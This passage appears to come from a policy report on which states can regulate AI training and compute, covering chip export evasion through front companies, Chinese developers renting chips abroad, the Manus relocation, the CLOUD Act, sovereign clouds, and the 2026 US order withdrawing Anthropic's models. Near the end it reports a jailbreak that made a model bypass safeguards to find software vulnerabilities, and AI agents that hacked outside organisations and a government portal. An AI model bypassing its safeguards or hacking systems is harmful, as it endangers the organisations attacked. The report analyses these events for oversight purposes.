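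Singapore's inquiry concerns only Singaporean law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on 24 November that it was continuing, as AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports. Officers had earlier questioned Alice Huang and released her because they found no basis for prosecution. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes fraud, such as lying to a supplier about where chips will go. Its police nevertheless helped with the American inspection in 2025. A home state might get similar help inspecting a training run in Singapore without persuading Singapore to adopt the home state's safety law.

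### Four tests of Megaspeed's nationality

Coverage of Megaspeed mixes three accusations, only the last of which depends on how a regulator classifies the company. The first is that chips physically went to China, which would break US rules whatever Megaspeed's nationality. The second is that Megaspeed rented chips to Chinese customers, which was generally lawful before November 2026. The third is that Megaspeed was itself a Chinese company, in which case its suppliers needed a licence under the headquarters rule even if the chips never left Malaysia.

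| Test | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | On the Singapore register since 2015 | Singaporean throughout |
| Ownership | Spun off from 7Road; Swiftdata now holds all the shares | Chinese before the spin-off, Singaporean afterwards unless Swiftdata has Chinese owners |
| Control | Conflicting accounts of who ran the company and from where | Chinese if the allegations about its managers are correct |
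| Customers | Pledge to Apex; reported advance payments for rentals | Probably served at least one Chinese group |

Ownership is a less certain test of jurisdiction than the filings suggest. Reuters traced Megaspeed's ownership to Swiftdata but did not name Swiftdata's shareholders. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* (2026) describes Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, as Megaspeed's controlling shareholder. If she controlled Megaspeed through Swiftdata or an agreement with Swiftdata's owners, Megaspeed's shareholder register would not have shown it.

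Her management role is also in dispute. According to media reports, she left as managing director in late 2023, but the Justice Department describes her as chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. A lawyer for Nvidia told a White House official that she was "not as important" there as she claimed. According to Cotton, by October 2025 the chief executive was a Singaporean living in Shanghai, and most executives were based in China. Employees told reporters they rarely saw the executives.

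If that is right, a "nerve center" test like the one in *Hertz* would probably have placed Megaspeed's headquarters in China. The control test is therefore the most likely of the four to have classed the company as Chinese under the 2023 rule. But it was also the hardest for a supplier to apply, because a chip distributor in 2024 could have looked up the director and shareholder in an hour but could hardly have found out which city the decisions were made in.

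The customer test differs because having Chinese customers does not make an operator Chinese. The test would have brought Megaspeed's data centres under the November 2026 rule on remote access if the rule had existed in 2024 and the rentals had been large enough. This test is the most useful for safety oversight because the identity of the developer that decides what to train on Megaspeed's machines matters more than the nationality of Megaspeed, the operator.

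Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes the opposite arrangement. It summarises a CBS News investigation, which found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Such a company is registered and located in the United States but has Chinese owners. The headquarters rule does not apply when it buys chips for use inside the United States.

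### Chips that Chinese developers rented openly

Megaspeed's case depends on hidden facts, but most reported rentals by Chinese developers do not. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their newest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, using computing power leased from non-Chinese operators. The practice had grown since April 2025, when the United States restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market.

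These leases were generally lawful because the operators were not Chinese and the headquarters rule controlled buying chips, not renting them. However, BIS warned in a May 2025 policy statement that a supplier or cloud company might need a licence if it knew that a developer based in China would train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This condition depended on the purpose of the training, so it was closer to safety regulation than to a limit on chips. But few operators had this knowledge, and the condition did not require them to ask for it.

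Some rentals put several companies between the developer and the chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai developer, had gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, an American server maker in which China's Inspur group has a stake. Aivres sold the servers to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat, which had found INF Tech as a customer. Aivres was not on the Entity List, although Inspur was. Each sale appeared lawful, and the machines stayed in Indonesia.

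In June 2025 the newspaper also reported that engineers from a Chinese developer had flown to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives and used about 300 rented servers. The developer had first signed the lease through a subsidiary in Singapore. When suppliers began to check Singaporean customers more closely, the data centre asked the developer to use a Malaysian company instead, so it set one up with Malaysian directors and an offshore parent. The developer still trained the model, although the tenant was now a Malaysian company.

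The largest reported plan is ByteDance's arrangement with the operator Aolani Cloud for roughly 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia, which The Wall Street Journal described in March 2026. At 40% of their theoretical speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. Unlike most of the countries in the surveys, Malaysia would then host a cluster that is large enough for frontier training and has a known developer as its main user.

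The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance also rented Nvidia chips in the United States, in data centres belonging to the American company Oracle. The export rules did not prevent this because the chips did not leave the country. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers and report those that trained large models with potential for malicious use. It did not adopt the proposal before the Biden administration left office.

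That proposal would have done more for safety oversight than the controls that followed. Under it, the host state's government would have learned that a foreign developer was training a large model, and the developer could have continued.

### The expected losses under the remote access rule

The new licence requirement begins at roughly 300 Blackwell chips. INF Tech's reported cluster is about seven times that size, and ByteDance's planned cluster is more than 100 times that size. On rented chips, small experiments can continue without a licence, but work on the largest models needs BIS approval.

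Developers have given few figures for how this would affect them. The Business Times (November 2026), in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. This is a worst-case estimate, and a company hoping for a licence has some reason to stress the damage. Still, it implies that Moonshot could keep training at home at around half the pace.

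According to the Financial Times, DeepSeek trained in China while other companies moved abroad, because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the controls. Chinese restrictions on sending personal data abroad also kept some work in China, such as adapting a model to a customer's private records. The recommender exemption protects part of the business of a large group such as ByteDance, but it doesn't help with language models.

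These rentals were little obstacle to a regulator in China. Alibaba's managers and most of its engineers were there, so the regulator could have required them to report a training run in Malaysia just as it could one in Hangzhou. The rentals were an obstacle for other governments, because neither the United States nor Malaysia had a law requiring developers to report what they were training.

### Manus's move from Beijing to Singapore

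Reuters uses the term "Singapore-wash" for Chinese firms' efforts to reduce their exposure to US-China tension by domiciling in Singapore. One such firm is Manus, whose founders developed an AI agent in Beijing and released it in March 2025. The American investment firm Benchmark led a funding round in April, and Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore within months.

Chinese media reported that Manus had about 120 employees in China, and that it moved some 40 core technical staff to Singapore and laid off most of the others. The company cleared its Chinese social media accounts and blocked users in China. It also dropped a planned Chinese version of its product that it had been developing with Alibaba.

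American investment law gave the company a reason to move. Since January 2025, US investors have had to report or avoid some investments in Chinese AI companies. A company counts as Chinese under the rule if it is incorporated in China, has its headquarters or principal place of business there, or is mostly owned by Chinese investors. Using a Cayman Islands holding company changes only the place of incorporation. Moving the managers and the business to Singapore can also change the headquarters and principal place of business, and selling all the shares to a foreign company ends the Chinese ownership.

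Meta announced at the end of December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for more than $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese ownership would remain and that Manus would end its operations in China. At that point Manus would have counted as foreign under almost any of the usual tests, because its main office, its market and its new parent were all outside China.

Even a test designed to disregard formal structure might have produced that result. China's securities regulator must approve some foreign share offerings by companies that are Chinese in substance. Under its 2023 rules, a company qualifies as Chinese if at least half of its revenue, profit or assets comes from Chinese companies and either its main operations or most of its senior managers are Chinese. Manus may have met the condition on managers, since Chinese citizens count wherever they live. But a company that has closed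 its Chinese business and sells only abroad would probably not meet the condition on revenue and assets.

### The order of 27 April 2026

China's government still asserted authority over the company. In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese law on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. In March the Financial Times reported that officials had called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and then told them not to leave the country. They could apparently still travel within China. The government did not announce the restriction, which is known from press reports.

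On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. It acted through the office that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Meta said the acquisition complied with the law.

The legal basis was China's security review of foreign investment, which is not an obvious fit because Meta was buying a company headquartered in Singapore. The 2021 measures apply to direct or indirect foreign investment inside China. They let the government review a deal that gives a foreign investor control of a business in a sensitive field, including important information technology. An investor that has already completed a prohibited deal must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier position.

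The short official notice did not explain how this counted as investment in China. The government could argue that Meta had indirectly acquired the group's Chinese subsidiaries, or technology that still belonged to them. That argument is stronger if the subsidiaries still held valuable assets when the deal closed.

China's law on technology exports, which the Commerce Ministry had mentioned in January, is another possible basis for jurisdiction. It covers the transfer of technology from China to another country through trade, investment or cooperation. If engineers in Beijing wrote the code, moving it to Singapore could have been an export. The move would have needed a licence only if the technology was on China's restricted list, which includes some AI techniques. It is doubtful that much of Manus's product was on the list, because the agent relied heavily on models from other developers,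 including Anthropic's Claude.

Under this second argument, China's claim still applies after technology developed there leaves the country, much as US export controls still apply to an American chip abroad. The European Community's 1982 objection that technology has no nationality would apply to both. China's claim depends on where the developer wrote its early code, which relocating does not change, so neither a headquarters test nor a data centre test captures it.

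The reported travel limits matter more for enforcement than the choice of statute. Chinese officials could not enter an office in Singapore or seize Meta's servers, but the founders were on Chinese territory. A company's former home state can keep this leverage for as long as the company's key people have families, property or citizenship there. Governments that need a court's approval to stop someone from travelling could not use this leverage as easily.

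The case is limited as evidence about frontier training. Manus built an application and did not train a frontier model, so it had no large cluster to move. China's order concerned who could own the company and did not require any tests or safeguards.

### Whether relocation remains workable

Some concluded from the order that relocation no longer works, because China now treats a company with Chinese founders and technology as Chinese wherever it goes. Others think that Manus handled the move badly and that other founders can still succeed. In their view, Manus drew attention to itself at every stage. It became famous in China, then dismissed its staff and shut out Chinese users, and within months agreed to be sold to one of the largest American technology companies without first getting Beijing's approval.

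Some evidence supports the more optimistic view. HeyGen, which makes AI video software, began in Shenzhen, moved to Los Angeles and closed its Chinese business before it became widely known. It did not sell itself to a large American company. A founder could also set up abroad from the start, or ask the Chinese authorities for clearance before transferring any technology.

But under these suggestions, a company either starts abroad, and so never relocates, or asks for clearance, and so accepts that its old home state has a veto. HeyGen may also have escaped attention because it moved before AI companies became so important to the Chinese government. The order probably makes it harder for a company to leave once it has built something valuable in China, without doing much to stop founders from leaving early.

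A headquarters-based safety rule needs to specify how long jurisdiction lasts after a developer moves. A government could keep its claim over a model that the developer had substantially trained before leaving, and require the developer to give notice before transferring it abroad. That claim would have a good territorial basis, because the training took place in the country. A claim over everything the founders built after the move would rest only on their nationality, and would end if they changed citizenship.

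### Cases that never come to light

All of these reports share a bias because they omit any arrangement that successfully concealed its Chinese links. Megaspeed attracted attention partly because it bought so much, and then because of a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. A buyer a tenth of its size, with quieter management, might have gone unnoticed. The reports therefore cannot show how common hidden control is or which methods of concealment work best.

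Criminal cases do not supply the missing evidence. The Justice Department counts 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the second Trump administration. That seems low compared with Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips have been smuggled into China, though a few large cases could account for many of those chips. Accusations can also be wrong, because a short-seller profits if investors believe its claims, and BIS can list a company without proving diversion.

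The published cases also leave out lawful arrangements, such as a bank renting a few hundred chips in Malaysia, because these aren't newsworthy. Foreign rentals therefore look more suspicious than they probably are.

### Changes on paper and changes in fact

| Arrangement | Changed on paper | Changed in fact | Did not change, or may not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Name, shareholder and directors | From a gaming company's affiliate to a large chip operator | Management from China, if the allegations are correct |
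| Rented chips | The tenant's nationality, where a local subsidiary signed the lease | Place of training and owner of the chips | The developer and its decision-makers |
| Manus | Headquarters, then the ultimate parent | Staff, market and investors | The founders' nationality and the origin of the technology |

Of these companies, Manus made the most real changes, yet China, its former home, intervened most forcefully. Megaspeed may have changed little except its formal ownership, but US suppliers could treat it as Singaporean for about two years. The outcomes differed because China knew who Manus's founders were and could bring them to Beijing, while American investigators had to work out from abroad who ran Megaspeed.

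Malaysia, as the host state, could have required Speedmatrix to name every customer using more than a certain amount of computing power, without first deciding whether Megaspeed was Singaporean or Chinese. That rule would have revealed Alibaba if Alibaba was renting the chips under its own name. If a local company with hired directors had signed the lease instead, Malaysia would have faced the same search for the real decision-maker as the United States.

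## Disputes over cloud regions run by foreign companies

When Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs a cloud region abroad, governments disagree about which government's orders the company must follow. They rarely have trouble identifying the operator, whereas Malaysia struggled to find out who was behind the companies using its data centres.

A customer who chooses a cloud region chooses where the provider stores data and runs work. The contract can fix that location, but it cannot change the provider's nationality, so the home state can still give orders to the provider's managers. Local storage alone does not keep foreigners from accessing the data. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) therefore distinguishes data localisation, a duty to store data inside a country, from data sovereignty, which also requires control over the technology that stores and processes it.

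### The warrant for emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of an email account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. The investigators served it on Microsoft at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were in a Dublin data centre run by a wholly owned subsidiary.

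The emails were in Dublin because Microsoft's system assigned each account to a data centre based on the country the user gave at sign-up, without checking it. Staff at some of Microsoft's American offices could retrieve the emails remotely with a database program.

The US government argued that the warrant worked like a subpoena, which requires a company to produce any material it controls, wherever that material is stored. The magistrate agreed and treated the United States, where officials would read the emails, as the place of seizure. A district judge upheld the decision and held Microsoft in contempt.

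The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, reversed this ruling in *Microsoft v. United States* (2016). American courts presume that a statute applies only inside the country unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the judges found no such indication in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Whether the case was domestic anyway depended on the statute's "focus", which the judges decided was the privacy of stored messages. In their view, the invasion of privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would access the emails, regardless of where the company was based.

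If the judges had decided that the statute focused on disclosure, they would probably have found the case domestic on the same facts. The same problem arises when engineers in San Francisco start a training run on chips in Norway. A legislature could avoid years of litigation by stating whether its safety law regulates the decision to train or the computing itself.

### Possession, custody or control

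The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Congress enacted the CLOUD Act on 23 March 2018, before the Court ruled. The Act requires providers to "preserve, backup, or disclose" data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, so in *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018) the Court declared the dispute moot and vacated the 2016 judgment without deciding where the conduct at issue had occurred.

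The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) explains that the test requires an American court to have jurisdiction over the provider and the provider to possess or control the data. Control includes being able to have the data produced from elsewhere. If a foreign subsidiary holds the data, the answer depends on how much control the parent actually has.

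Under the CLOUD Act, the United States can easily establish jurisdiction over a provider headquartered there, but it can also have jurisdiction over a foreign provider that directs enough of its business at the American market. The Act therefore combines elements of a home-state rule and a market-state rule, neither of which depends on where the data centre is.

Other countries claim similar powers, and the department lists more than a dozen, including France and Ireland. In September 2025 a court in Ontario ordered the French cloud company OVH to produce customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia, although OVH argued that complying would break French law. The EU's e-evidence regulation, which has applied since August 2026, lets authorities in one member state demand data directly from a provider in another, wherever the data is stored.

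### Article 48 of the GDPR

Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, appears to block orders from foreign courts and authorities to hand over personal data. Such an order can be enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which one government asks another to collect evidence.

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), whether Article 48 applies to an American order for data depends on who receives the order. It applies if the American authority writes directly to a company in Dublin, but not if the authority serves the order on Microsoft in Redmond and Microsoft asks its Dublin subsidiary for the data. The subsidiary must still have a legal basis for processing the data and separate grounds for sending it abroad. Microsoft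 could therefore be held in contempt of court in the United States if it refuses the order and fined in Europe if it complies. American courts may weigh both countries' interests before they enforce such an order, but they don't have to defer to European law.

Article 48 would rarely obstruct a safety regulator, because it covers only personal data, and a record of how many chips a developer used contains little of that. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has a similar rule in Article 32 for non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the Union. But Article 32 allows some foreign orders without a treaty if they are specific, give reasons and can be challenged in court. A narrow request for training records might meet those conditions, while a demand for a complete model would face stronger objections, including over trade secrets.

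### Sworn answers in Paris

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. it-daily's *Microsoft* reports that he said he could not. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes him as saying, "If we are compelled, we provide the data".

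In May 2026, the rapporteur of a French National Assembly inquiry repeatedly asked Microsoft, Google and Amazon whether they would have to hand over data once their appeals had failed, according to the transcript (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Microsoft France's president did not answer yes or no. She said that the company contests every request, has never disclosed data from a European public administration, and had one case involving a private company in the past three years.

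Google's representative said it cooperates with judges wherever it operates. Amazon's representative said the company had never given the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States, and that its servers prevent its own staff from accessing customers' data. The chair doubted that the companies could give exact figures, because some American intelligence orders are secret. Google publishes only broad ranges for these orders, such as 0 to 500.

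The testimony suggests that the United States rarely uses this power against European organisations, at least openly. But the companies' record of past requests is weak evidence of how they would respond to a safety regulator that wanted training records every month.

### Orders that cut off a customer

In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. Khan then lost access to his Microsoft email account. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended services to the court. Microsoft later asked a British parliamentary committee to correct evidence it had given about the episode. According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*,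 Microsoft says that it stayed in contact with the ICC throughout and that the ICC decided who had access.

Who disconnected the account matters less for jurisdiction than for Microsoft's reputation, because on either version an American order led to the loss of a service in the Netherlands, although the court itself was not under sanctions. Sanctions generally forbid American companies to provide services to a listed person, so they can take effect without anyone retrieving data or entering a building. A provider's home state could use the same power to cut off a developer's access to rented chips.

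Jurisdictions other than a company's home state can also influence its services abroad. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on the refiner. Neither India nor the United States had sanctioned it. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days.

A provider can also act without any government's order. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content. Those records therefore gave it enough evidence to stop a particular use abroad, but only after journalists had told it what to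 look for.

### Ownership structures and sovereign clouds

European governments have responded by promoting "sovereign clouds", a term that covers several different arrangements. The strictest test in common use is France's SecNumCloud, a security qualification awarded by the national cybersecurity agency. To qualify, a provider must have its headquarters in the EU, limit non-European shareholders to 24% each and 39% together, and have technical safeguards against foreign access. Google's representative told the National Assembly that Google could never qualify because its nationality and capital are American.

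| Arrangement | Example | US order for data | US order to stop service |
|---|---|---|---|
| American provider stores data in Europe | Microsoft's EU Data Boundary | Covers whatever the provider can retrieve | The provider can suspend the account from the United States |
| American provider owns a separate European cloud | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Depends on the parent's actual control | The parent can instruct its subsidiary, but European staff run the system |
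| European company runs American software | Bleu, S3NS | No American parent to receive it | The supplier can end updates and support |
| Customer holds the encryption keys | Available with several providers | The provider can hand over only unreadable data | No protection |

Amazon launched its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026. Its representative told the inquiry that the cloud is physically separate from Amazon's other infrastructure, has only European staff running its daily operations, and could keep working if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. These arrangements make it harder for a manager in Seattle to copy a file secretly. But Amazon still owns the company that runs the cloud, and control under the CLOUD Act depends on the facts. If the parent can replace the European directors, an American court might order it to use that power. No published judgment appears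 to have tested such a structure.

Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's software on machines disconnected from Microsoft's own cloud. Thales controls S3NS, in which Google has a non-voting observer's seat. In December 2025, S3NS received a three-year SecNumCloud qualification that covers infrastructure but not finished applications such as office software. Bleu and S3NS have good grounds to resist an American demand for data because no American parent controls them. An American court would have to claim jurisdiction over Bleu or S3NS directly, or over an owner with business in the United States.

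Both still depend on an American supplier. If the US government barred Google from supporting S3NS, S3NS would lose updates, including security fixes, though its existing machines would keep running at first. It would also need American-designed chips to expand its AI services.

In an earlier arrangement, Deutsche Telekom's subsidiary T-Systems acted as trustee for Microsoft's German cloud from 2016, so Microsoft could not access customers' data without permission from T-Systems or the customer. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021. The service offered fewer features than Microsoft's ordinary cloud, and demand was weak. A structure with stronger legal protection may therefore fail if customers can buy a better product elsewhere.

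The European Commission's purchasing rules reflect these trade-offs. Under its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025, the Commission scores bids on eight criteria, with 10% of the score for legal exposure to foreign states and 20% for the supply chain. According to Google's testimony, the Commission has since chosen a consortium that includes S3NS for some of its sensitive work. In France, the National Assembly's inquiry examined its final report behind closed doors on 8 July 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 47* (2026).

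These arrangements serve customers who fear a foreign government, but a safety regulator also has to consider the risks customers themselves pose. If a developer trained a dangerous model on S3NS's machines, the structure would prevent American investigators from accessing it, and encryption with customer-held keys could also prevent French investigators from doing so.

### Stored data and a running computation

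Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on an American operator's chips in Dublin. Developers regularly save a model's state in files called checkpoints so they can resume training after a fault. If investigators had probable cause to believe that the checkpoints contained evidence of a crime, a CLOUD Act warrant could require the operator to preserve them and hand over copies, along with the account records. But training a large model is not in itself a crime, so in most cases investigators could not obtain a warrant.

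Even with a warrant, US authorities would receive only a copy of what the operator had stored. The CLOUD Act requires companies to preserve, back up and disclose data, but it does not let authorities enter the data centre, attach monitoring equipment, question the engineers or stop the chips. The Act covers only companies that offer computing to the public, so a developer that trained models in its own private data centre might fall outside it, although an ordinary subpoena could still require its records.

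The United States could ask Ireland for help through their mutual legal assistance treaty. The U.S. Department of Justice says such requests can take many months, so a 90-day run might be over before Ireland answered. These treaties are also meant for collecting evidence of crimes, and Irish police might have no power to halt a lawful computation.

Stopping the run would require a different law. The home state could order the operator to suspend the account, as it can under sanctions, or give an order to the developer itself, as the United States did when it made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The operator can act quickly, but suspending the account may only delay the developer, which could rent similar chips from another company and resume the run if it had a copy of the latest checkpoint. An order to the developer would apply wherever it went next.

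Ireland would face the same problem in using its powers over the site once the checkpoint had left the country. The cloud disputes are good evidence that a home state can obtain records from abroad, but weaker evidence that it can supervise activity there.

### Data embassies and the Saudi draft law

Some host states have offered to give up part of their claim to jurisdiction. In 2017 Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first "data embassy", a server room in Luxembourg that holds copies of Estonia's most important state registers. Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. As with an ordinary embassy, the room remains part of Luxembourg's territory, but Luxembourg has promised not to use some of its powers there.

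Saudi Arabia proposed extending this idea to commercial computing. In April 2025 its communications regulator published for consultation a draft Global AI Hub Law that described three kinds of data centre. A private hub would serve a foreign government, much like the Estonian data embassy. A company would run an extended hub under a foreign country's law, by agreement with the Saudi government. A virtual hub would serve a provider's ordinary customers, whose content would remain under the law of a foreign state approved by the Saudi cabinet. That state's courts could issue orders about the content, and Saudi authorities would help carry them out.

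For stored data, the draft would remove much of the conflict seen in the Microsoft case, because a court in the customer's country could order disclosure without Saudi law blocking it. This would still depend on the Saudi government's willingness to keep its promise during a serious dispute, since Saudi police could still reach the building, its electricity and its local staff.

Training is a harder case, because the guest country might have no rules on frontier training to apply. The Saudi waiver could then remove the host state's supervision without replacing it. A safer agreement would let the host state suspend its powers only while the guest country inspected the site and shared its findings. The draft was mainly meant to attract foreign customers, and it set no safety conditions for training.

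### American operators in Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates has kept its claim to jurisdiction over data centres on its territory while accepting American operators. In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 will build the campus, and American companies will operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American chips. It also agreed to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

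The first part, Stargate UAE, has a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, with OpenAI and Oracle as operators. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42, and the same number to the Saudi company Humain. Each allocation is about the size of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, so it is large enough for frontier training.

The agreement gives the United States two kinds of influence in Abu Dhabi. It can give orders to the American operators because they are US nationals, and it can refuse further chips if the UAE breaks its promises. Refusing chips is most effective while the campus is still growing. Once American developers depend on the site, the UAE gains influence too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that host states could use such dependence in a diplomatic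 dispute, because relocating large clusters is slow and expensive.

The announced terms deal mainly with security and investment. They do not require either government to review training runs or give American safety inspectors a right of entry. But the two governments already have to discuss who operates the site and who uses the chips, so they could add reporting on large training runs more easily than countries without such discussions.

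### The strikes of 1 March 2026

On 1 March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centres designed so that a failure in one zone does not spread to the others. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in the UAE region went offline. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes outages in banking and payments.

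The host states seem to have suffered damage from the attack partly because the operator, Amazon, is American. According to Brookings, Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported US military and intelligence operations.

The United States kept all its legal authority over Amazon during the attack but could not use it to keep the buildings running. The US could protect them only through military force and the cooperation of the UAE and Bahrain. These host states had undisputed authority over the sites but could not keep them safe either. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host state can guarantee a data centre's physical safety. Google's charitable arm helps fund Brookings' research on the subject, but the damage in March supports the point.

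Providers can move stored data out of danger more easily than computing power. Amazon's representative told the French inquiry that the company had helped Ukraine secure more than ten petabytes of government data within hours of the Russian invasion in February 2022. A developer could similarly copy a checkpoint to another continent, but could not as easily move tens of thousands of chips with their cooling and power supply. The reports of the March strikes describe disruption to ordinary cloud services, not to frontier training. If a strike interrupted a training run, the developer could resume it elsewhere, but a regulator that relied on records or monitoring equipment inside the building could lose its evidence.

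## Enforcement in 2026 by home, market and affected states

In June 2026 the United States, Anthropic's home state, made the company withdraw its two most capable models worldwide within hours, without sending anyone to a data centre. In the autumn the European Union, a market state for American models, questioned Anthropic and OpenAI about AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Australia was an affected state, meaning a country where a model causes harm, regardless of where the developer, the computers and the customers are. It learned in September that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government portals in June.

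### From release to withdrawal in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use and blocked many requests about hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of pre-launch tests on Fable's safeguards, involving the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers.

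Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a "jailbreak", a way to prompt Fable to bypass its safeguards and identify software vulnerabilities. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the government says the company refused. Bracy quotes a senior official in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

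The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed online.

Anthropic complied but objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to other companies would halt almost all new releases. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, disagreed, saying the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work.

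The published evidence favours Anthropic on the technical point, although most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The United States could not have had Kimi withdrawn by writing to its developer.

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July.

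### The letter's legal basis

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules may not restrict. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* traces the letter to the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and to section 744.22 of the export regulations, which restricts exports for military-intelligence purposes.

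Section 744.22 was an odd choice because it concerns users from only some countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered nationals of every foreign country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce did not say which military-intelligence use the models would serve.

It is also doubtful whether Anthropic exports anything when it answers a foreign user's prompt. The user receives text, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. US export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and its opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion.

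Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay questions this argument. The rules exclude finished programs from deemed exports, even though programmers can likewise work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code.

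*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) finds the order's legal basis plausible but unclear for remote use. The rules fit the model's weights best, so they could most easily restrict foreign employees who handle the weights. They might also cover answers containing information needed to build cyberattack tools. To justify banning all foreign access on that ground, the government would have to show that Fable's safeguards could not block those answers.

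In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it. BIS was more cautious in its November rule on rented chips, which did not restrict the rental itself.

No court had ruled on these questions before the government lifted the order. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the change of policy a week later may have left the court little to decide. Anthropic's compliance is therefore better evidence of the government's practical power than of its legal authority.

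### Headquarters, product and nationality

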